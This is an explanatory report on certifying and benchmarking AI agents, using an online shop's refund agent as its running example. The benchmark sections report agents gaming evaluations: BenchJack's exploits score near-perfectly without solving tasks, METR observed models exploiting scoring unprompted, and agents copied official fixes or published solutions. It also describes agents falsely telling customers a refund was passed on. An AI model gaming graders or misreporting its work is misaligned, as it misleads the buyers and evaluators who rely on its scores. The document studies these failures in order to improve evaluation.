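# Third-party certification, benchmarking and reliability guarantees for AI agents and services

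## Why buyers of AI services need outside verification, and who provides it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund or editing code, rather than only answering questions. Companies that buy agents can rarely inspect them, so they rely on laboratories that run tests, firms that issue certificates, sites that collect ratings and insurers that pay after a loss. Third-party verification means checks by someone who neither sells the system nor uses it. Food, company accounts and consumer products have long had such checks. AI gets less scrutiny of this kind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers. Several of its authors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

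Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle the 10,000 refund requests it receives each month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy, and pays or declines. A wrong refund costs the shop $200 on average, so every percentage point of error costs $20,000 a month. The error rate matters more to the shop than almost anything in the sales brochure, but the shop cannot see it. It has to judge the agent from a demonstration, because only the vendor has the failed tests and the complaints of earlier customers.

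### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market, using second-hand cars as the example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). An owner learns over time whether a car is any good, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for people with good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners drop out.

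The same thing can happen with refund agents. Suppose an agent saves the shop $70,000 a month in staff time, before the cost of mistakes. A good agent gets 0.5% of requests wrong, which means 50 wrong refunds and a $10,000 loss, so it is worth $60,000 a month. A bad agent gets 3% wrong, which means 300 wrong refunds and a $60,000 loss, so it is worth only $10,000. The good agent's vendor spends $40,000 a month on engineering and testing, while the bad agent's vendor spends $5,000.

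If half the agents on sale are good and the shop cannot tell which, an agent picked blind is worth $35,000 on average, so a sensible shop offers no more than that. Good vendors need $40,000, so they leave the market or stop testing and become bad vendors. Shops realize that only bad agents remain and offer at most $10,000. No shop overpays then, but a bad agent creates only $5,000 a month of value above its cost, while a good one would have created $20,000. With these figures, good vendors stay only if at least 60% of the agents on sale are good.

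Akerlof also gave an example in which trade stops altogether. Car quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

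Akerlof's argument requires the seller to know more than the buyer. He showed that when both are equally ignorant, trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. This matters for AI because vendors often do not know how their agents will fail in a particular business. An outside check may therefore have to reveal what the vendor knows but withholds, or measure something that nobody has measured yet.

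### How far the argument fits AI agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Since the market for agents has not vanished, Akerlof's argument is better read as describing a pressure on the market than as forecasting its disappearance.

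Still, buyers have little public information about how agents perform in safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and found no information about third-party testing for 23. They worked from public documents and correspondence, so some of those agents may have passed unpublished tests, but buyers read the same public documents. They also found that an outside firm had tested the security of HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, by trying to break into it, and that HubSpot had published neither the method nor the results.

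Machine-readable advertisements are no better. Agents can now find and hire other agents through shared protocols. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) points out that two of the main protocols describe how to call a skill but have no field for how often it works, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish identical listings. The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements.

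*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people choose between good and bad AI systems. In the experiment, 330 people made 30 judgements each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could hand any judgement to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. People who saw no quality information picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random. They also learned little over the 30 rounds, using AI too seldom where lemons were rare and too often where they were common.

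Other groups saw a label with each system's measured accuracy, though a third of the lemons also scored well on it. The label still helped people avoid lemons, and it raised their earnings except where nine systems in ten were bad. In that case, three lemons had the same high score as the single good system, so a person who followed the label had one chance in four of choosing well. A label is therefore less useful when more bad products can earn it. Even participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions.

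The experiment used fixed prices and simulated sellers, so it cannot show whether good vendors would leave the market. The pool of systems also changed after every round, whereas a shop can stay with one vendor and learn from experience.

A car owner eventually finds out how good the car is, but the shop may never learn of some of its agent's mistakes. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain, while those it wrongly pays have every reason to keep quiet. Mittal calls this kind of failure "confident-wrong", meaning that the answer is fluent and well formed and shows no sign of trouble. Economists use the term credence goods for services whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards, and refund handling is partly such a service. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) explains that buyers in these markets cannot discipline experts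 by choosing well, and that negligence is often impossible to prove.

### Four remedies

Akerlof expected institutions to develop in response to the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing. For AI agents, the available remedies are tests, certificates, reputation and promises backed by money.

The shop can test the agent by giving it old requests whose right answers are known and counting the mistakes. This gives direct evidence of how the agent handles the shop's own work, but good tests are expensive to build, and a hundred shops considering the same agent would each pay for much the same tests.

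A certificate spreads that cost across many buyers. One verifier, meaning any outside party that checks claims about an AI system, examines the agent against a written standard, and the buyers rely on the result, so they have to trust the verifier. Mittal suggests that verifiers publish a signed record of the test that others can rerun, which would make a verifier more like a notary than a judge. Mittal concedes that some abilities are too expensive to retest, and for those buyers would still have to trust the verifier.

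Reputation depends on past customers' experience. They rate the agent, and a vendor with a good reputation loses future sales when its agent disappoints them. Reputation works only as well as customers can recognise a bad result.

A vendor's promise to pay for its agent's mistakes moves the loss from the buyer to the vendor. If vendors agree to repay the shop $200 for every wrong refund, the shop will pay up to $70,000 a month for any agent, since mistakes no longer cost it anything. The good vendor pays back $10,000 and keeps $60,000, while the bad vendor pays back $60,000 and keeps $10,000. Each ends up with what its agent is worth, without the shop having to tell them apart. This requires someone to count the wrong refunds and the vendor to have enough cash to repay them. An insurer can back a small vendor, but insurance has well-known problems of its own, such as attracting the worst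 risks.

According to Mittal, any of these remedies must make overclaiming unprofitable for a bad vendor. The cost of keeping up the claim through tests and repeated dealings, *c*, must exceed the gain from overclaiming, *g*. In the refund example, a bad vendor that passes for a good one can charge up to $60,000 a month instead of $10,000, so *g* is as much as $50,000 a month. A certificate that a bad vendor can obtain once for $20,000 will not deter it from overclaiming.

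### Who checks, and what the words mean

Testing and certification have a settled vocabulary, which two international standards bodies publish jointly as ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). It sorts checks by who makes them:

- A first-party check comes from the provider. A vendor's internal tests count, and so does the work of a hired consultant whom the vendor controls.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as the shop running its own trial.
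- A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

In the same vocabulary, testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, for instance the share of wrong refunds in a batch of requests. An audit gathers evidence and judges how far it meets stated requirements. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a system or organisation meets a written standard. A vendor's statement of this kind about its own product is called a declaration. In accreditation, a higher body approves a verifier as competent and impartial. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity provides no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so a shop that wants its money back needs a contract that provides for it.

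| Party | What it supplies | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model or agent, and first-party test results | The vendor's own count of errors |
| Deployer | Knowledge of the job, and records of real outcomes | The shop's refund policy and monthly decisions |
| Standard-setter | Written requirements | A ceiling on wrong refunds and a rule for counting them |
| Tester | Measurements | An error rate on a set of trial requests |
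| Auditor | A judgement on evidence and practices | Whether the vendor investigates errors and logs changes |
| Accreditor | Approval of verifiers | Confirmation that the tester is competent and impartial |
| Insurer | A price for the risk, and payment after a loss | Cover for an expensive run of errors |
| Court | A binding decision in a dispute | Whether vendor or shop bears the loss |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. The tester or auditor often issues the certificate as well, and the start-up AIUC is developing standards, audits and risk models for AI insurers. The "developer" may also be several companies, with one supplying the language model and another building the agent on it.

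### Underwriters Laboratories

The usual historical model for combining these roles is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American safety-testing organisation. Its authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), traces it to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of new electrical wiring ran close to plaster and jute. Fire insurers considered refusing cover, but wrote the policies after bringing in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire station the next year, with backing from two regional insurers' organisations and, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, $350 worth of equipment.

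In 1906 Merrill added a label for products that met the standard. The lemons problem could be deadly for buyers of fire-protection equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* reports that bogus equipment was easy to market. UL inspectors visited factories to check that the products being made still matched the tested sample. In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers and charged manufacturers for testing whether or not their products passed. About half the products submitted in that period passed.

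*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurers should play the same part for AI. All three writers founded or advise AIUC, which would profit if insurers did. The history also shows that a certifier's test can be correct and still miss a hazard. UL's first official test, in March 1894, correctly found that an asbestos paper was fireproof, though it was not the insulator its maker advertised. The test did not cover the effects of breathing the dust. By UL's own account, its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools.

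### Why an agent is harder to certify than a toaster

UL-style certification depends on a product staying much the same after testing and on other units closely matching the one tested. A toaster meets both conditions. An AI agent that handles refunds differs from a toaster in several ways, starting with randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can bring a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Because one correct answer establishes little, the tester has to estimate the probability that the agent answers correctly.

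Agents also change after the test. A vendor can replace the underlying model and keep the product's name, price and advertisement. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. UL re-examined appliances at least once a year, which was often enough for appliances, but an agent can change much sooner. ISO/IEC distinguish "verification", which confirms that claims about results already obtained are true, from "validation", which confirms only that claims about an intended future use are plausible. The shop is relying on the second kind of claim, because it is buying the agent to handle next month's refunds.

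An agent's results also depend on the systems it connects to. The refund agent needs an order database and a payment system, and perhaps another company's fraud-checking agent. An outdated delivery record can lead to a wrong refund even if the model makes no mistake. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents as a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect the model. Errors also accumulate when agents work in sequence. Mittal calculates that three agents, each right 85% of the time, produce a correct final result only about 61% of the time if their failures are independent. Failures are often related, though. Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a second agent brought in to check the first may make the same mistake.

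Finally, an AI agent's inputs vary far more than a toaster's. A refund agent has to handle whatever customers write, including half-remembered order numbers, three complaints in one message, and text written to trick it into paying. No test set contains all of that, and an agent's reliability differs from one kind of request to another, so an error rate measured on requests about phone cases may not hold for a shop that sells sofas. Mittal's example of an honest capability claim takes this into account. It includes a reliability of about 0.91 on a named and dated benchmark, a warning that accuracy falls on documents longer than roughly eight thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads), the version of the model behind the agent, and an expiry date thirty days away.

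## What a benchmark score shows and how it can mislead

Mittal's example of an honest capability claim starts with a score on a named benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and people use it to compare systems. A public benchmark score may be the only measurement that a shop choosing a refund agent can get without paying for a test.

### One task from start to finish

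Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, created τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), a widely used benchmark for such agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets its tasks in an imaginary online shop, with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and an imaginary airline. The agent deals with one customer in each task.

In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and to know how much each would save.

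A language model plays Davis, following instructions that the agent never sees. The agent has the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Software called the scaffold connects the agent's model to the tools and the conversation. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the only correct final state, in which the bottle is on its way back, the refund goes to Davis's credit card and nothing else has changed. The program also searches the agent's messages for the two savings, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent passes the task if both checks succeed, and the published score is the share of tasks it passes.

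An agent's score can depend as much on its scaffold, the software that runs the model, as on the model itself. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, lists OpenAI's o4-mini twice with the same reasoning setting, once at 56% and once at 18%, apparently because the scaffolds differed. A vendor that quotes only the score of the model inside its product has therefore not told a buyer how the product performs.

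Comparing databases is fast and needs no human judgement, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss bad conduct. For example, an agent that processes the return without asking Davis to confirm passes despite breaking the shop's policy.

### Wrong passes and wrong fails

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two properties that a score depends on. A benchmark has outcome validity if it passes agents that complete a task correctly and fails those that don't. It has task validity if agents with the ability under test can solve every task and agents without it can't solve any.

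The airline half of τ-bench failed on task validity. In 38% of its 50 tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, scored 35%.

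This also makes higher scores hard to interpret. Of the 50 tasks, 19 require no action and 31 require some. An agent that scores 60% has passed 30 tasks, which could be all 19 that require no action and 11 that require some, or 30 that require some and none that require no action. Its success rate on tasks that require action could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 97%.

Other faults lower the scores of good agents. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a science task that tells the agent to list drugs in a standard chemical notation, while the grading program looks for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports a similar problem in the original. Some simulated customers have several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the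 agent's choice matches the answer key only by luck.

### Four audits

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 popular agent benchmarks, turned the problems they found into a checklist, and applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting their results. The team also ran experiments to measure how much the flaws affected scores. On KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics chips, weak tests had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, websites had changed since the benchmark came out, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and understated one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

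Checking by hand is slow, so later teams have used AI models as auditors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to check the instructions and grading rules of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault, such as contradictory instructions or a wrong answer key, in 25.7% of the tasks and a minor fault in another 15.1%. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13.2%, probably because most of its answers are numbers that a program can check. The rate was 20.6% for agent tasks. It was 42.2% for safety tests, which makes benchmarks a weaker basis for certifying safety.

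The AI auditor makes mistakes too. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for all major findings, about one task in five would have a major fault. But the auditor fully matched only 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a computer's command line, had independently identified. The one-in-five estimate is therefore rough and could be too high or too low. When the team removed the tasks with reported faults, average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by 9.6% and some models changed rank.

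A faulty task does less harm if no agent exploits it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how high an agent can score without doing the work. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

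It reported 219 flaws, which the team sorted into eight kinds. Some benchmarks stored the answers where the agent could reach them. Others ran the grader in an environment that the agent could alter, or relied on test reports that the agent could change. Other flaws included loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic and excessive permissions.

BenchJack shows what shortcuts an agent could take, not what the agents on a leaderboard did. Some real agents have taken such shortcuts, though. BenchJack reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the project's history. Agents can take shortcuts even if the vendor doesn't intend it. BenchJack also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the scoring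 in more than 30% of evaluation runs without anyone asking them to.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such behaviour in 2,385 traces (records of real runs) from 15 benchmarks. Their procedure, HackDetect, used an AI model to find runs whose scores overstated the ability under test. They counted a run only if the agent's answer depended on a shortcut, so they excluded runs where an agent opened a hidden file but its answer did not depend on it.

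Five of the groups of traces contained no misleading runs, but on Frontier Science 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) were misleading. In most of these, the agent had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution instead of working it out. A company that wants an agent to look things up may not mind, but the score then measures searching more than scientific reasoning.

The team preselected suspicious traces for five of the benchmarks, so those percentages do not show how common the problem is. HackDetect was fairly accurate on Frontier Science. On 53 hand-labelled traces, it flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent copied a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent did the work.

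In five cases the team could compare scores with and without the problem, and found that it inflated them by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, so an agent could get a perfect score without cheating.

### Answers seen in advance

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Coding benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because many take their tasks from public software projects, which AI developers also use as training data.

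SWE-bench Verified, the clearest case, has 500 tasks, each built from a real bug report, and uses hidden tests to decide whether an agent's fix works. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers reviewing each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, which found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, accepted a fix only if it used a function name that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the percentage does not describe the whole benchmark, but even if every other task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

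To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. GPT-5 could see the answers, so OpenAI also checked that it had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or official fixes, sometimes word for word. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that remembers the official fix can pass a test that demands a detail the task never mentions, while an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix fails.

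OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In eight months, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. If 30% are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of the 80 points, so at least 10 must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix would pass.

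Contamination can also come from the scaffold. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed a group of *TAU-bench Airline* results because the scaffold that produced them contained examples from the test.

### Results left out

Selective reporting can raise a score even when every task is sound. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks. It scores 50% on average, but luck moves the score by about 7 points between runs. A vendor that runs the benchmark ten times and publishes only the best score can expect to report about 61%. A buyer who sees only that score cannot tell whether it came from a single run or the best of ten.

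The scoring software can unintentionally leave out results. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench treated an empty reply or a garbled tool call as a technical fault. It retried the run up to three times and, if the problem continued, dropped the run from the average. A small model called Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the team counted such runs as failures, as a customer would whatever the cause, the score fell to 28.7%. Strong models' scores changed little.

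### Where τ-bench stands in late 2026

The name "τ-bench airline" now covers several sets of tasks. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the airline's policy. The Princeton team now bases its main results on the other 26, as *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains, and publishes separate rankings for them, such as *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, an expanded release of the benchmark, includes many repairs from outsiders. Yano and colleagues started from a partly repaired version and still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid.

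OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to the companies that host AI models, runs a version of τ-bench called τ²-Bench. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* explains that the service chose this benchmark because models generally do well on it, so a low score points to a problem with the hosting company. The scores below are all labelled with some form of the name "τ-bench airline".

| Measured by | Airline tasks | Agent or model | Score |
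|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Original 50 | GPT-4o, 2024 | about 35% |
| *τ-bench (airline, original)* | Original 50 | Highest score listed | 58.8% |
| *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* | 26 without known faults | Most consistent agent | 83.1% |
| OpenRouter | τ²-Bench | GPT-5.1, top on 20 November 2026 | 80.0% |
| Yano and colleagues | Repaired, in Japanese | Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% |

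The table shows that a score means little without the version of the benchmark. The rows differ in tasks, scaffolds and models, so they do not show how much agents improved. The table also suggests that the older tasks no longer separate the best models well. According to Sierra, leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Sierra has added a harder set in which an agent for a bank must find the right rules among 698 documents. When Sierra released this set in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first try.

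### Remedies and what they cost in openness

Keeping the tasks secret is the most direct protection against contamination. OpenAI recommends having experts write new tasks privately, as it did for its benchmark GDPval, where trained reviewers grade the work. This is expensive, and it prevents outsiders from inspecting the benchmark, which is the main way of finding faults. Zhu and colleagues could check the ten benchmarks they studied because the tasks and grading code were public. With a private benchmark, buyers have to trust its owner to find and admit mistakes. In the HackDetect results, four of the five groups of traces with no misleading runs came from internal test suites. Secret tasks may offer fewer shortcuts, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

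Publishing an agent's traces lets other people see how it reached its score and find more faults in the tasks. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues let their auditor read traces as well as task files on eight benchmarks, it reported major faults in 8.5% more tasks. But traces also reveal the questions and often the answers, which may end up in the next model's training data. To limit this, the Princeton leaderboard encrypts its traces and publishes instructions for decrypting them. That should keep the answers out of data that developers collect automatically, though it will not stop a developer from decrypting the traces deliberately.

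Repeating runs costs money but does not reduce openness. On the Princeton leaderboard, one run through the airline tasks cost between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and scaffold, yet every listed result comes from a single run. The Princeton team did reproduce the results itself, which makes it harder for a vendor to submit only its luckiest attempt.

Tasks can be repaired in public, but scores from before and after a repair are no longer comparable. Removing tasks also gives each remaining one more weight. With 26 left, each is worth almost 4 percentage points. Sierra accepted fixes from Amazon and Anthropic, whose models are tested on the benchmark, but because the tasks are public, others can check whether a change favours either company.

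Fixing known flaws is not enough to secure some benchmarks. The BenchJack team fixed the flaws it had found and then attacked the benchmarks again. On four well-designed benchmarks, three rounds of fixes and attacks cut the share of tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work from nearly 100% to under 10%. On benchmarks where the agent and the grader shared an environment, new exploits got around the fixes, and the team concluded that such benchmarks need to be redesigned.

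Automated audits have made it much cheaper to look for faults. Tu and colleagues used AI models to find 12 faults in a science benchmark that had passed through several rounds of human review, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In a separate test, auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15. The owner of a private benchmark could run a similar audit without publishing the tasks, but buyers would still have to trust the owner's report of the results.

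### What the shop can conclude

A benchmark score is a poor forecast of a shop's losses, because the agent's error rate in the shop could be much lower than on the benchmark, or higher. Claude Fable 5 passed 84.5% of the shop tasks in the Japanese version of τ-bench. If it failed the other 15.5% of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, and each failure was a wrong refund costing $200, the shop would lose $310,000 a month, more than four times the $70,000 that the agent saves. But the benchmark's tasks are meant to challenge agents, and many combine several requests, while much of a real shop's work may be simple. A failed task may also mean only that the agent left a figure out of its reply, which would cost the shop far less than $200. The error rate could be higher in the shop because its customers may include fraudsters, while the simulated customers mostly just want help.

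Public scores are more useful for comparing agents. If one agent beats another by 30 points on the same version of a benchmark, with the same scoring rules and several runs each, it is probably better at that kind of work. A gap of 3 points between two agents near the top may come from luck or faulty tasks. The shop should ask the vendor whether the test was run on the product being sold or only on the model inside it, and how empty replies were scored.

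An agent can get a perfect τ-bench score and still mislead customers, because the scoring program mostly ignores what the agent tells them. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes six tasks from an online shop's support desk that test what the agent says. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the finance department has not approved it. A bad agent promises the money or falsely claims to have passed the request to finance. Either response would leave the shop with an angry customer a week later, but a check of the database would miss the problem because no payment goes out.

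The shop can get a better answer by testing agents on its own old requests, which the vendor has never seen. It should first check the test in two ways, both based on the recommendations of Zhu and colleagues. First, it should score an imaginary agent that never pays anything. If 30% of the test requests deserve a refusal, that agent will score 30%, so the shop should score real agents separately on requests they should pay and requests they should decline. Second, it should score decisions that experienced staff have confirmed as correct. Any that fail point to mistakes in the test, which the shop can fix before it tests real agents.

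## Measuring reliability and how many tests a guarantee needs

Testing an agent on the shop's old requests produces an average, such as 97% correct. The average does not show whether the agent would decide the same request the same way tomorrow, and luck can make it too high. Researchers study consistency by running each task many times. Ordinary statistical methods can estimate how much chance might have affected a test result, and therefore how many tests a guarantee needs.

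### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Three measures with similar names describe repeated attempts at the same task:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

Pass@k suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result. For example, a programmer who can run ten versions of a program through the same tests needs only one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench for work such as settling refunds, where a shop cannot make eight attempts and keep the best outcome.

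To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent passes a task in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 54%. Squaring 6/8 is quicker but gives 56%, and this shortcut makes pass^k too high on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the equivalent shortcut makes pass@k too low.

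An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding in all of eight independent attempts at a task. This probability, averaged over tasks, is called pass^8. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 58% (half of 1 plus half of 0.8^8). If an agent always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%.

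Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on eight attempts in a row. If it had been equally likely to fail every task, the second figure would have been about 2%, so its failures were largely concentrated in particular tasks.

The shop's expected monthly loss depends only on the agent's average success rate, so an agent that gets 99% of requests right costs the same whether its mistakes fall at random or all concern gift cards. But gift card mistakes are much easier to deal with, because the shop can send those requests to staff. Even agents that fail a task only some of the time tend to make the same mistake when they do. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a blog post from Toloka, which sells AI evaluations, looked at tasks that a model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.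 About 74% of the time, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way.

Requiring repeated success can also change which agent looks best. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, which ranks in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 is just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on single attempts (68% to 67%) but behind it when they must succeed three times in a row (53% to 58%). *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to separate consistency from average success, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.87 to GPT-5.2's 0.78.

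### Twelve metrics from Princeton

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power expect more of a reliable system than repeated success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from such fields and measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The Princeton team released a first version in February 2026 and a corrected one later that year.

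| Metric | Calculation | A poor score in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed | The same request brings a payment, then a refusal |
| Consistency: mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each action | The agent checks the delivery record only on some runs |
| Consistency: order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that differ in sequence | The agent sometimes pays before it reads the policy |
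| Consistency: resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more | One request costs 2 cents, and its twin costs a dollar |
| Robustness: faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy | A payment times out, and the agent reports success |
| Robustness: environment | Accuracy with changed data formats, divided by normal accuracy | The agent misreads dates after a database update |
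| Robustness: prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy | "Money back" works and "refund" does not |
| Predictability: calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate | The agent is 90% confident and right 55% of the time |
| Predictability: discrimination | How often a success had higher confidence than a failure (0.5 is guessing) | Right and wrong refunds get the same confidence |
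| Predictability: Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | Either of the two problems above |
| Safety: compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | The agent skips the identity check |
| Safety: harm | 1 minus the average severity of violations | The agent reveals another customer's address |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They keep safety separate because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but does something disastrous in the other 1%.

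The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and handle files. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data. It also asked the agents afterwards how confident they were, and used a language model to check whether they had broken any rules.

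Accuracy rose steeply over the two years of releases, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but often had trouble with reworded instructions. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

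Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has the newest results, though its latest models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) are older than the market leaders in December 2026. Readers can compare two OpenAI models using Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 adds its GAIA results, and the *Provider* page for Google covers the Gemini models.

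| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
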